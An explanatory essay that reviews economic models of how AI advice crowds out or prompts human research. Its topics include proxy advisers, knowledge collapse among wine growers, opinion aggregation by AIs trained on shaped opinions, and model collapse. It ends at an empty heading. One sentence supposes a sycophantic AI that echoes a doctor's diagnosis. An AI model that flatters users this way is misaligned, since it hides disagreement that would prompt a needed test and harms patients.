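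AI advice costs users little or nothing, so price doesn't ration it, but it still crowds out people's own research. If the recommendation is nearly free, everyone follows it, as in the obedient equilibrium, and the adviser has to be more accurate than the 79% shareholders would have achieved without it. That threshold is much lower than 92%, though still well above the 65% accuracy of any one shareholder's research.

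Lower fees therefore help if the advice is good or if shareholders have already stopped doing research, but they can do harm if some research is still going on. Publishing the adviser's accuracy can also do harm. Suppose the adviser is right 70% of the time on half of all companies and 50% of the time on the rest. Shareholders who know only the 60% average keep doing most of their research. Once they know the adviser's accuracy for each company, they ignore it where it is right 50% of the time but stop all research where it is right 70% of the time, and votes at those companies are then right only about 67% of the time.

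The adviser does no damage if shareholders would not have done research anyway. If research cost each shareholder more than about $20,000 in this example, nobody would do it even without an adviser, and any advice better than a coin toss would improve the vote. Many routine votes may be like this. Daly said that some investors vote only because they believe regulators expect them to, and admitted that the SEC's own past guidance had encouraged these investors to treat a proxy adviser as legal cover. They would be unlikely to do careful research if the advisers disappeared.

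### When advice prompts research

In 2026 the economists Berno Buechel, Lydia Mechtenberg and Alexander Wagner gave a more favourable account of proxy advisers. If the advice comes early enough, a disagreement between the adviser and the company's board can prompt shareholders to do research they would not otherwise have done.

Suppose one investor's vote decides the matter, and the board's recommendation is right 80% of the time. Her own research would be right 75% of the time. Even if her research contradicted the board, she would think the board more likely to be right, so she has no reason to do the research.

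Then she gets a recommendation from an adviser that is right 75% of the time and whose mistakes are independent of the board's. The adviser and the board agree in 65% of cases, and when they do, they are right 92% of the time. In the other 35%, the board is right only 57% of the time, and research would now raise her chance of voting correctly by 18 percentage points. If she does research whenever they disagree, she votes correctly 86% of the time instead of 80%. The adviser's recommendation alone would never have changed her vote, so the whole improvement comes from the research.

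The argument needs two assumptions that Malenko and Malenko's model does not make. First, shareholders must already have some reason to trust the board, so that they would approve its proposals without checking and would learn something new when the advice disagrees with the board. In the model, the board tells them nothing. Second, shareholders must see the advice before they decide whether to do research. In the model, they choose all their sources at once.

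In the example, if the investor had to commit to research before seeing the advice, she would pay for it every time but need it in only 35% of cases, so it would add 6 points of accuracy on average instead of 18. If research must add at least 10 points to be worth its cost, she does it only if she sees the advice first.

Early advice is not enough to prompt research, however. The school governor also heard from the AI before she decided whether to do research, but she had no view of her own for its answer to contradict, and the answer led her not to do any. An AI is more likely to prompt research if it answers after a person has reached a provisional conclusion but while she can still investigate, as when a doctor makes a first diagnosis, sees that the AI disagrees and orders another test. A sycophantic AI that repeats the doctor's diagnosis removes the disagreement that would have led to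 the test.

A more accurate adviser can also lead people to do less research. Suppose the investor researches a vote only when doing so would raise her chance of voting correctly by more than 15 percentage points. With an adviser that is right 85% of the time, she investigates disagreements and votes correctly 90% of the time. If the adviser improves to 87%, she sides with it in every disagreement without checking and votes correctly only 87% of the time.

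### JPMorgan's replacement for proxy advisers

In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset-management business replaced proxy advisers with its own AI tool, Proxy IQ, for votes at American companies. The Business Times' *JPMorgan replaces proxy advisers with AI for voting US shares* reports that the tool will manage votes and analyse data from more than 3,000 annual meetings. The bank had already removed the advisers' recommendations from its voting systems. According to The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes with Its Feet on Proxy Advisors* (2026), portfolio managers use the tool's data to guide their votes.

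Little is known about how well it works. Morningstar's *6 Charts on Sustainability and Governance Proxy-Voting Trends in 2026* (2026) gives figures for the whole American market after JPMorgan and Wells Fargo reduced their reliance on advisers. The number of shareholder proposals on governance and sustainability that came to a vote fell by 34%, to 331. The fall is more likely due to the SEC, which had stopped giving its opinion on which proposals companies could leave off the ballot. Average support, excluding proposals from activists who oppose such causes, held steady at 28.0%. This suggests that the banks' change caused no great upheaval, but the figures cover too many investors to show whether JPMorgan's own votes became better or worse.

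If JPMorgan's tool makes different mistakes from ISS and Glass Lewis, the change adds some independence to the market. That advantage would shrink if many investors built similar tools on the same few language models. Daly expects that AI agents will soon be able to read hundreds of company filings and recommend votes that fit an investor's stated values, almost for free. He adds that people need to review what the agents produce. Proper review takes much of the same work as research, and the condition that Holstein and colleagues derived also applies to it.

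### Advice to someone who can keep investigating

The governor could either do one afternoon of research or none. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study a person who can gather as much or as little information as she likes after hearing from an AI. The cost depends on how much uncertainty she expects the information to remove. She weighs this cost against the benefit of a better decision, but Chen and colleagues judge the AI only by the quality of her decision.

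They prove that if there are only two possible answers, such as which of two boilers is better, AI advice never lowers the average quality of decisions. Roughly speaking, a person who can investigate in small steps continues until she is sure enough. The AI gives her a head start, so she does less work but ends up at least as close to the truth. The governor's decision got worse because she had to do the whole afternoon's research or none of it. The theorem therefore applies better to research that can be split up, such as reading a few more pages, than to research that can't, such as ordering a biopsy.

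With three possible answers, advice can do harm even when research is perfectly divisible. In one example, 10% of patients are severely ill and gain 3 units of benefit from a treatment, 30% are mildly ill and gain 1, and the other 60% would lose 3. Without AI, the doctor runs tests before deciding, and treats about 86% of the severely ill, 44% of the mildly ill and 1.4% of those the treatment would harm. The average benefit is 0.364 per patient.

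An AI then identifies every severely ill patient without error, and the doctor treats them all. Treatment would harm two in three of the remaining patients and help the others only a little, so the doctor no longer finds further tests worthwhile and treats none of them. The average benefit to patients falls by 17.6%, to 0.300. The earlier tests had been worthwhile mainly because of the severe cases, but they had also found many of the mildly ill. The doctor benefits because she no longer spends any time on testing. When that time is counted, the net value of her decisions rises from 0.120 to 0.300, so whether the AI did harm depends on whether her time should count.

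Advice can also draw attention to the wrong question. In a second example, staff sort cases into four categories. A correct label is worth 30 units in three of them and 5 in the fourth, which is routine. Without AI, staff concentrate on telling the three important categories apart. The AI's advice often makes the routine category look more likely, so they spend less effort on those distinctions. The loss is only 0.6%. Chen and colleagues prove that advice never lowers decision quality when every category is equally important and the cost of information follows the standard formula based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

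Both examples are theoretical, and Chen and colleagues chose the numbers to show that harm is possible, so the examples don't show how common harm is. The researchers also prove that in any setting where some advice would be harmful, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first lowers the quality of decisions and only later raises it. Along the way, the advice becomes good enough to stop people from investigating before it is good enough to replace what they would have found.

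Clearer explanations can have the same effect. If an AI's advice is harder to interpret than doing the research directly, people ignore it and investigate for themselves. Once the advice is easy to understand, they may use it and do no research of their own. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations track follow-up tests and checks as well as final decisions. A hospital that counted only its severe cases would see its treatment rate rise from 86% to 100%, but would overlook the mildly ill patients its doctors no longer found.

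## How the stock of shared knowledge can shrink over time

When people stop doing their own research, others lose what they would have learned from it. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns mostly about her patient, but she may also notice something about the disease that helps other doctors. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens to this shared knowledge over many years when AI gives people good advice about their own cases. In the worst outcome, called knowledge collapse, the advice stays accurate but nobody knows enough to use it.

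This harm comes from everyone cutting back on the work that used to inform everyone else. It occurs in the model even though the AI gives each person separate advice with separate mistakes, so it doesn't depend on correlated errors.

### Two kinds of knowledge from the same work

Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish general knowledge, which a whole community can use, from context-specific knowledge, which concerns one person's situation. Suppose 1,000 wine growers share a region with a mildew that keeps evolving. Knowledge of how the current strain behaves is general, while knowledge of the state of one grower's vines this year is context-specific. Her spraying works only if she is roughly right about both.

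When the grower inspects leaves and tries sprays, she learns mainly about her own vines, but also a little about the strain. The growers' association combines everyone's findings into one estimate for the following year. Her contribution to that estimate is tiny and helps other people later, so she ignores it when she decides how hard to work. This is the externality in the model, and it exists even without AI.

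Now an AI examines photographs of her vines' leaves and estimates the vines' condition. In the baseline model, the AI adds nothing to what growers in the region know about the strain.

### How much effort a grower makes

Let G(P) be the chance that an estimate with precision P lands within one unit of the truth. It is 68% for a precision of 1 and 95% for a precision of 4. If X is the precision of the region's estimate of the strain and Y the precision of a grower's estimate of her own vines, she succeeds with probability G(X) × G(Y). (The paper also allows general knowledge to be worth something by itself.) Her own precision is

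Y = s + λe + τ,

where s is what she knows to begin with, e is her effort, λ is how much a unit of effort teaches her about her vines, and τ is the precision of the AI's advice. Effort costs her e^α/α, with α above 1. She works until a little more effort would cost as much as it gains her:

λ × G(X) × g(Y) = e^(α − 1).

Here g(Y) is the rate at which extra precision raises G(Y).

The left side is her reward for a little more effort, and the two kinds of knowledge affect it in opposite ways. General knowledge raises G(X) and so encourages effort, because it is worth examining her vines closely if she knows what to do about what she finds. Good AI advice raises Y, which lowers g(Y) and so discourages effort, because the better her estimate already is, the less she gains from improving it.

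### How the stock changes from year to year

The precision of the region's estimate is the stock of general knowledge. If each unit of effort adds k to it and N growers share their findings, a year's work raises it from X to X + kNe. The mildew then evolves, which adds a variance of D to the estimate. So

next year's X = 1/(D + 1/(X + kNe)).

The paper is theoretical and does not estimate these quantities, so these numbers are only an illustration: s = 1, λ = 4, k = 1, N = 1,000, D = 0.25 and α = 1.2. Without AI, the growers together add about 102 units a year, which keeps the stock at 3.85. The stock can never exceed 4 because the mildew keeps changing.

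Suppose an AI with a precision of 1 arrives. The growers' effort falls by 92%, so they add 8.4 units, and the next year's stock is 1/(0.25 + 1/(3.85 + 8.4)), or 3.02. If the AI is instead twice as precise, their effort falls by 99.7%, they add 0.28 units, and the next year's stock is 2.03.

| Year | Stock, weaker AI (τ = 1) | Growers who succeed | Stock, stronger AI (τ = 2) | Growers who succeed |
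| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 3.85 | 72.6% | 3.85 | 72.6% |
| 1 | 3.85 | 80.4% | 3.85 | 87.1% |
| 2 | 3.02 | 77.6% | 2.03 | 77.6% |
| 3 | 2.87 | 76.9% | 1.42 | 70.2% |
| 5 | 2.83 | 76.7% | 0.90 | 60.3% |
| 10 | 2.83 | 76.7% | 0.48 | 46.8% |
| 20 | 2.83 | 76.7% | 0.25 | 34.8% |

With the weaker AI, the stock of shared knowledge falls and then levels off, and growers remain better off than before. The stronger AI is clearly better in its first year, but by the third year, growers who use it succeed less often than they did without any AI, and the stock keeps shrinking toward zero. The AI still describes each vineyard as accurately as it did on the first day, but growers know less and less about how to treat the mildew.

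### When collapse is a stable outcome

A nearly empty stock keeps falling instead of recovering if effort shrinks faster than the yearly loss to the evolving mildew. When X is small, G(X) is proportional to the square root of X, and effort is then proportional to X raised to the power 1/(2(α − 1)). The yearly loss is about D × X². Effort therefore shrinks faster than the loss when 1/(2(α − 1)) is above 2, which means α is below 1.25.

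With α = 1.2, a tenfold fall in the stock makes the yearly loss 100 times smaller but effort 316 times smaller, so the growers can't replace what is lost. With α = 1.5, effort becomes only ten times smaller, so the stock recovers. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when α is above 1.25, any community that starts with some general knowledge ends up at the same positive level. AI lowers that level but does not create a trap.

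Below 1.25, the outcome depends on the AI's precision. In the growers' case, general knowledge can survive only if that precision is below 1.52. Just under that limit, survival also depends on the starting stock. At a precision of 1.5, the stock settles at 0.78 if it starts above about 0.25 and shrinks to zero if it starts lower.

An exponent α below 1.25 implies that people react very strongly to incentives. Halving the reward for effort would cut effort by 94% at α = 1.25 and by 97% at α = 1.2. At α = 2, a standard assumption in economics, it would cut effort by half. If α were 2 for the growers, the stronger AI would lower the stock of knowledge only from 3.95 to 3.89 and would permanently raise their success rate from 83% to 89%.

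### Why the best AI may not be the most accurate

More accurate advice raises welfare directly but lowers it by shrinking the stock of shared knowledge. As the advice improves, the direct gain from further accuracy falls because there is less error left to correct, while the loss grows because shared knowledge is worth more at the margin when it is scarce. Under a mild technical condition, Acemoglu and colleagues prove that long-run welfare rises with the AI's precision up to some point and falls beyond it. For some communities that point is zero, so any AI advice makes them worse off in the long run.

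The growers' welfare, defined as their success rate minus the cost of effort, is 0.67 without AI. It peaks at 0.77 when the AI's precision is about 0.93. At a precision of 1.5, welfare falls to 0.55, below its level without AI, even though general knowledge has not collapsed. Above 1.52, welfare is zero in the long run.

Growers' welfare also peaks when effort is less responsive, but at a much higher AI precision. With α = 2, the peak is at a precision of about 5. An AI that precise would by itself be right about a vineyard 97% of the time, and growers would still be far better off with it than without it. So the model gives a strong reason to restrain AI only if people cut their effort very sharply.

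### Limiting the accuracy of advice

Acemoglu and colleagues propose that a regulator add random noise to the AI's advice to make it less precise. Where shared knowledge could collapse, the best policy they find has two phases. The regulator first suppresses the advice completely until people have rebuilt the stock of knowledge, then permits advice up to the precision that maximises welfare. If the stock is already large enough, the first phase is unnecessary.

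Limiting the AI would leave growers worse off at first. If a regulator capped the stronger AI at a precision of 0.93 from the beginning, 80% of growers would succeed in the first year instead of 87%. Growers would do about equally well with or without the cap in the second year, and better with it from the third year on. If the regulator waited until year 20 and then suppressed the AI completely, 26% would succeed that year instead of 35%. A year later, with the cap in place, 74% would succeed.

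That quick recovery is too optimistic because the model assumes growers can return to full effort at once. People who had not examined a vine for twenty years would first have to relearn how. The paper also ranks policies by average welfare over an unlimited future, so losses during a suppression phase of any fixed length do not affect the ranking, even though they harm people at the time, such as patients who get a worse diagnosis.

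Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, consider the cap politically infeasible for most purposes, because no developer wants to make its own product worse and a country that imposed the cap alone would fall behind. They think rules are more feasible in particular professions, several of which already restrict how people may give advice. The MIT Stone Center, which published the model, adds in its summary *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) that other policies to reduce reliance on AI may also work, but does not specify any.

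The model also supports sharing people's findings more widely, a remedy that doesn't reduce accuracy for users. Better pooling always raises welfare at the high-knowledge outcome. If ten regions with the same mildew combined their findings into one estimate shared by 10,000 growers, the collapse threshold would rise from 1.52 to 2.20. The stronger AI would then leave the stock at 1.70, and growers would succeed 74% of the time. With only 100 growers, the threshold would be 0.89, and even the weaker AI would cause a collapse.

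These figures also show that pooling has limits, since a community ten times larger can tolerate only a moderately better AI. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that in very large communities the threshold grows only with the logarithm of community size.

Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, also wants better pooling, but he blames the economy more than the technology. He thinks companies can profit by selling predictions about individuals, while few people earn much by checking and maintaining shared knowledge. He favours public institutions that reward verification. Paying for knowledge would also address the externality. According to The National's *AI models must complement, not cannibalise, knowledge creation* (2026), AI developers already pay for some new data, which partly restores the incentive to produce it.

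### If AI adds to general knowledge

The baseline assumption that AI contributes no general knowledge is already false in some fields. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention an AI search that found faster ways to multiply matrices, a basic operation in computing. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are available to all biologists.

Acemoglu and colleagues cover this case in an extension. If AI adds a fixed amount z to general knowledge each year, the rule becomes

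next year's X = 1/(D + 1/(X + kNe + z)).

The stock can then never reach zero, even if nobody makes any effort, so complete collapse is impossible.

If the stronger AI adds just one unit a year, about 1% of the 102 that growers added before they had AI, the stock settles at 1.63 instead of running out. Growers then succeed 73% of the time, slightly more often than before AI and with almost no effort. If it adds ten units a year, they succeed 84% of the time. The first few units matter most because keeping the estimate reasonably good takes far fewer than 102 a year.

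In the extension, more precise advice still lowers the stock of shared knowledge if the amount AI discovers (z) is held fixed. The paper's warning is weaker, though, because progress in AI may raise z as well as the precision of advice (τ). If each new model also discovers more, the stock could grow.

The size of z will differ between fields. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to produce real novelty where a computer can check the result, as with formal proofs, and much less where checking is slow or expensive. Mathematics is therefore the most favourable case. By contrast, a new treatment for mildew needs at least a season of field trials, however quickly an AI proposes it.

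AI might also help people share what they find. Kallel and El Louadi suggest that it could turn a doctor's difficult case into a publishable report with little extra work. In the notation above, that raises k, the amount of general knowledge per unit of effort. In another extension of the original paper's model, pooling improves exponentially with the AI's precision. With α = 1.2, general knowledge still vanishes as the advice becomes ever more precise, unless each extra unit of precision makes pooling at least 12 times as effective. The required factor is so high because of the same extreme responsiveness of effort. With α = 2, a factor of about 1.6 would be enough.

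### People who would keep learning anyway

Everyone in the model is identical, lives for one period and learns only to make their own next decision. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real communities mix generations. Anthropologists think that grandmothers, who are past having children but still highly productive, helped human groups pass on skills. Senior doctors and engineers similarly train juniors and correct standards. Better AI advice gives them little reason to stop, because they don't do this work for the private benefit that the advice replaces.

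Robbins points out that such people would enter the equations as z does, as a contribution that remains even when everyone else's effort falls to zero. If just ten of the 1,000 growers kept working as hard as they did before AI, together they would add about one unit a year, and the success rate would again settle at about 73%.

This is a strong objection to the prediction of complete collapse, but it doesn't rule out a long decline. The stock would still fall by more than half, and when the ten growers retired, their successors would come from a generation that had hardly examined a vine. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2025 model by Enrique Ide in which automating entry-level work interrupts the transfer of skills from experts to novices. Experts can therefore stabilise the system only if somebody keeps training new ones.

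Curiosity and professional duty have a similar effect. In *AI Will Not End Human Knowledge*, neosimbionte replies to the paper that people do not learn only because it is efficient. The paper partly allows for this by saying that compulsory training, as in medicine, makes effort less responsive to incentives. But a minimum of effort that people put into learning regardless of AI also provides a steady inflow of knowledge, which removes the trap.

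### How sharply people cut their effort

Collapse depends on how responsive people's effort is, which nobody has yet measured. Kallel and El Louadi call this the pivotal unknown and expect it to vary widely. Licensing, legal liability and reputation give surgeons reasons to keep learning, and someone fixing a spreadsheet lacks those reasons. Collapse is therefore more plausible in some fields than in others, and an average for the whole economy would be of little use.

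One proposal is to compare firms or regions that adopt AI at different times and track public contributions such as documentation and shared solutions. These measures would miss any discussion that moves to private chats or company wikis. Acemoglu and colleagues cite falling activity on Stack Overflow and Wikipedia as evidence for their mechanism, but some of that activity could have moved there too. The model leaves out the possibility that people use the time AI saves them for other work that adds to general knowledge.

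Kallel and El Louadi suggest a further test. If the theory is right, they say, AI recommendations should eventually get worse in fields where general knowledge has eroded. That would be evidence of a wider feedback loop, but the original equations don't imply it. In those equations, the precision of the AI's advice stays constant while people's ability to use it declines. A closer test would look for fields where AI still assesses individual cases well but people make worse decisions.

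The two critics also note that people have long feared that new tools would harm human knowledge. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, for example, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful. The critics take the failure of such predictions as a reason to doubt similar fears about AI, but only a limited one, because earlier tools mostly stored or spread people's reasoning, while AI can do the reasoning itself.

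### An earlier model, based on narrow answers

In Peterson's (2024) model, from *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, AI also harms shared knowledge, but because its answers leave out unusual ideas. The advice in the 2026 model is accurate and does harm only by discouraging effort.

Peterson represents the truth as a bell-shaped distribution with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people choose whether to draw a sample from the whole distribution, draw a cheaper one from an AI, or draw nothing. The AI's samples all fall within 0.75 standard deviations of the average, which excludes about two fifths of the distribution. The latest 100 samples make up public knowledge. People earn more if their sample moves public knowledge closer to the truth, so they have some reason to look for neglected ideas.

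Peterson measured the gap between public knowledge and the truth after 100 rounds, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was 0.09 when AI samples cost the same as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper and 0.40 when they were half price. It was smaller when people learned quickly which kind of sample had been worth its cost. It was also small when the AI left out only very rare ideas.

Most of the long-run damage comes from generational change. Each new generation assumes that the ideas its predecessors used are all there are, and the AI then samples from the middle of that narrower range. Without generational change, rare ideas would become rarer, but the problem would not get steadily worse. In Robbins's argument, generational change instead protects against the loss, because older people pass on the rare ideas rather than letting them disappear.

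There is some evidence for Peterson's premise. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reports that chatbots exposed users to a much narrower range of knowledge than a basic web search. The researchers tested 27 models on 155 topics, according to 24tv.ua's *Штучний інтелект звужує кругозір людства і загрожує глобальним колапсом знань*, a Ukrainian news report. Even GPT-5's answers were 18.5% less diverse than Google's search results. That figure is hard to compare with an AI that never mentions two fifths of all ideas, and newer models gave somewhat more diverse answers than older ones.

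## What happens when the AI learns from opinions it has shaped

People who consult an AI write posts, reviews and reports, and developers train later versions on that writing. The new version then learns partly from its predecessor's answers, repeated by people who believed them. This loop can distort what a group believes even if everyone works as hard as before, whereas in the wine growers' case the harm came from falling effort.

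Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model an AI that learns from opinions it has shaped. They find that it can correct a group's bias or make it worse, depending on whose opinions it learns from, who uses it and how quickly it updates.

### Adding an AI to a group that averages opinions

The model builds on a rule that the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974. Under this rule, each person repeatedly replaces her opinion with a weighted average of her own opinion and those she hears.

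Suppose Anna and Ben are planning a village festival and estimating how many visitors to expect. Anna's evidence points to 600 and Ben's to 300. Their evidence is equally reliable, so the best estimate is 450. Each time they talk, Anna gives her own opinion a weight of 0.8 and Ben's 0.2, while Ben gives Anna's opinion 0.4 and his own 0.6.

After one conversation Anna says 540 and Ben says 420, and they eventually agree on 500. If s is the weight of Anna's evidence in that final answer, another round of averaging must leave it unchanged, so s = 0.8s + 0.4(1 − s), which gives s = 0.667. Her evidence counts for too much because she listens to Ben less than he listens to her. Acemoglu and colleagues call the distance between the final answer and the best estimate the learning gap, which here is 50 visitors.

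Now add an AI that learns from both of them:

AI's new answer = ρ × (its old answer) + (1 − ρ) × (weighted average of people's opinions)

person's new opinion = (1 − β) × (average of the opinions she hears) + β × (AI's answer).

The weights in the first line are the training weights, which measure how much each person's opinions count in the AI's training data. The AI's persistence, ρ, is high if it updates slowly. A person's reliance on the AI is β. Suppose that ρ is 0.5, β is 0.3 for both people, and the training weights are equal. The AI's first answer comes from the opinions they held before either consulted it.

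| Round | Anna | Ben | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 600 | 300 | none yet |
| 1 | 540 | 420 | 450 |
| 2 | 496 | 463 | 465 |
| 3 | 482 | 473 | 472 |
| In the end | 476 | 476 | 476 |

The AI starts with exactly the right answer and then moves away from it, because it learns from opinions that already lean toward Anna's. The group still does better than it did without the AI, because Anna's evidence ends up with a weight of 0.587, which is closer to the ideal 0.5.

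If Anna writes far more than Ben, so that the training weights are 0.9 and 0.1, her evidence gets a weight of 0.778 and they settle on 534 visitors. With these numbers, the AI helps if Anna's training weight is below two thirds, her influence without the AI, and does harm if it is above that. To remove the bias completely, her training weight would have to be about 0.32, well below an equal share.

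Updating more slowly makes good training weights better and bad ones worse:

| Anna's training weight | Weight of her evidence, ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.604 | 0.587 | 0.535 |
| 0.9 | 0.754 | 0.778 | 0.851 |

An AI that updates slowly stays close to its first answer for a long time and pulls people toward that answer. This is useful only if the first answer gave each person's evidence roughly the right weight.

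### Why fast updating is hard to get right

A developer who knew exactly who talks to whom, and who relies on the AI, could choose training weights that help. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that such weights always exist in the two-group version of their model. But developers don't have such precise knowledge, so the researchers also ask whether any one set of weights would help across a wide range of networks and patterns of use.

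Suppose a region has two communities, one twice as large as the other, and people are 50 times as likely to be in contact with someone from their own community as with someone from the other. Everyone's evidence is equally good, so the larger community's evidence should get two thirds of the weight. The AI's training weights match the communities' sizes.

| Who relies on the AI | Weight of the larger community's evidence, ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.99 |
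| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| Only the smaller community, almost completely | 96.7% | 79.2% |
| Only the larger community, almost completely | 22.8% | 62.0% |

When the AI updates quickly, the community that ignores it gains influence. Its members keep supplying their own opinions, while the AI's users mostly repeat its earlier answers, so the AI drifts toward the views of the people who use it least.

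Changing the training weights can't solve this, because no single set of weights works in both the second and third rows. At a persistence of 0.5, the AI improves on 79.5% only if the larger community's training weight is below about 11% in the second row and above 91% in the third. The slow AI improves on 79.5% in both rows with the same training weights, though only barely in the second.

The paper's main theorem generalises this. Some range of training weights helps in every case if persistence is above a certain threshold, but no range does if persistence is below it. The threshold is at least 0.5, according to the proof. In this example, it is about 0.98 if contact within a community could be anywhere from 5 to 50 times as likely as contact across communities, and about 0.90 if it could be only 5 to 10 times as likely.

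This test is demanding because the weights have to work for every level of reliance in each community, from almost none to almost total. Failing it doesn't mean that a fast AI does harm in a typical case. Speed is relative to how often people talk. An AI that developers retrain twice a year is slow compared with daily conversation, while one that searches today's posts before answering is fast. This model also assumes that the truth never changes, so a slow AI never goes out of date.

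When both communities rely on the AI equally, its effect on the learning gap depends on which community the training is biased toward. If the larger community in this example has a training weight above 80%, the AI always widens the gap, and more segregation widens it further. Giving the smaller community more than half of the training weight can help if reliance is low and segregation is moderate. This overcorrects when segregation is low, and gives the larger community's evidence too little weight when segregation is high.

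### Model collapse and the value of old data

The slow AI does well because it keeps a record of what people thought before they consulted it. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about training data in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They describe "model collapse", which happens when each generation of a model learns from the previous generation's output. Rare content disappears first, and the output of later models bears little resemblance to the original data.

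Chance alone can cause this. If one text in a thousand mentions a rare disease, a random sample of a thousand texts leaves it out 37% of the time. A model that learned only from a sample without the disease would never mention it, and neither would later models trained only on that model's output.

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. The models got worse at predicting real text. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, the decline was minor.

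In practice, developers usually add new data to what they already have. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared adding data with replacing it, using small language models that wrote children's stories. Errors rose with each generation of models when generated stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the generated stories were added to the old ones. Image models were a partial exception, as their errors still rose slowly when data was added and the faces they generated lost details such as glasses.

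The researchers also proved a version of this for simple linear models. When each generation's data replaces the earlier data, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. When the data accumulates instead, the second generation adds only a quarter as much error as the first, the third a ninth, and so on, so the total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first generation's error. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) notes that accumulation limits the error even if people can't tell the real data from the generated data, as long as they keep all of it.

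*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this, finding that mixing in real data does not generally prevent collapse unless the generated share shrinks to almost nothing. Much of the dispute is about definitions, as *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) argues. A model whose error levels off at 1.64 times its original size has not collapsed in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' sense, but it is still worse than a model trained on clean data. Most of this theory also follows a single line of models, whereas thousands of models learn from one another's output through the web, as *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) points out.

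Keeping old data protects a shared adviser best on questions that people wrote about before they had AI. On newer questions, such as next year's interest rates or a new drug, AI may have influenced every recorded opinion.

### One AI for every topic

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare a single "global" AI with "local" ones that each cover one topic. They prove that replacing the local AIs with the global one makes learning worse on at least one topic.

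Suppose the larger of two communities lives on the coast and knows about fish stocks, while the smaller one lives in the hills and knows about landslides. People are five times as likely to be in contact with someone from their own community as with someone from the other. Without AI, the coastal community has 76% of the influence on what everyone ends up believing, and the hill community has 24%. This split is wrong for both topics, because the community that has all the evidence on a topic should have all the influence on it.

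A global AI that uses the same training weights for both topics can change the split, perhaps to 60% and 40%, but the two shares still add up to 100%. Two local AIs can do better, because one learns about fish only from the coast and the other learns about landslides only from the hills. If people give a weight of 0.3 to their own community's AI and 0.1 to the other, and persistence is 0.5, the coast's influence on the fish question rises to 88% and the hills' influence on the landslide question to 56%. These add up to 144%, so no such global AI can match both.

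The proof assumes that a "global" AI uses the same weights for every topic. A real language model can give doctors' writing more weight on medicine and sailors' writing more weight on tides, which would make it more like a collection of local AIs. The theorem is therefore a stronger argument against using the same weights for every topic than against large general models. The theoretical model also treats people who know nothing about a topic as if they believed the answer was zero, and others include that zero when they average opinions. If those people said "I don't know" instead, much of the problem would disappear even without AI.

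Separate AIs can also divide people. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback. One model in each pair got 90% of its feedback from Democrats, and the other got 90% from Republicans. Across three model families, the two models then chose different answers to 12% to 41% of new survey questions on which the parties differ. In a smaller test with one model, answers differed on 31.9% of questions after separate feedback and 3.8% after pooled feedback.

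The 90% split is deliberately extreme, but some political sorting already occurs. In an earlier experiment that Törnberg and colleagues cite, Republicans were more likely to choose Grok and Democrats to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid them for accurate answers. The two papers are compatible because they divide people differently. In Acemoglu and colleagues' paper, each local AI learns from the people who have evidence on a topic. The AIs in Törnberg and colleagues' experiment learn from people who share a political outlook, which gives those people no special access to the facts.

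### When new evidence keeps arriving

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, each person gets one piece of evidence at the start and then only averages opinions. Anna never sees another ticket sale, and she keeps relying on the AI just as much even if it does badly. These assumptions make distortions permanent. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules* (2026) studies people who keep receiving new evidence while combining one another's opinions, using rules that can differ between people and change over time. It proves that everyone in this setting eventually reaches the truth, so badly chosen weights slow learning but don't stop it.

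New evidence may not be enough if the loop also makes people too confident. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group whose members take a new measurement each round and report their beliefs to an AI, which combines the reports and sends back the result. Each user treats this result as independent evidence, although it includes her own earlier opinion, so she becomes too confident. The AI then learns her inflated confidence and passes it on.

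Whether this gets out of hand depends on one product:

(number of users) × (the AI's trust in each user) × (each user's trust in the AI).

A trust of 0.1 means counting someone's stated precision at a tenth of its face value. With 100 users, a trust of 0.1 in one direction and 0.2 in the other, the product of the three numbers is 2, so confidence doubles each time it goes around the loop. Real evidence arrives only at a steady rate, so errors in the first few measurements come to outweigh all later ones. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then never settles on the truth. If the product is below 1, recycled confidence fades and everyone eventually settles on the truth.

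With 100 users, trust only slightly above 0.1 in both directions is enough to cross the threshold. This assumes that trust in each person stays the same as the group grows, but Qiu and colleagues admit that people usually trust each member of a large group less. If the AI's trust in each of its 100 users were 1/100, lock-in would require the users' trust in the AI to exceed 1, meaning that they would take its stated confidence at more than face value.

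### Evidence from simulated and real users

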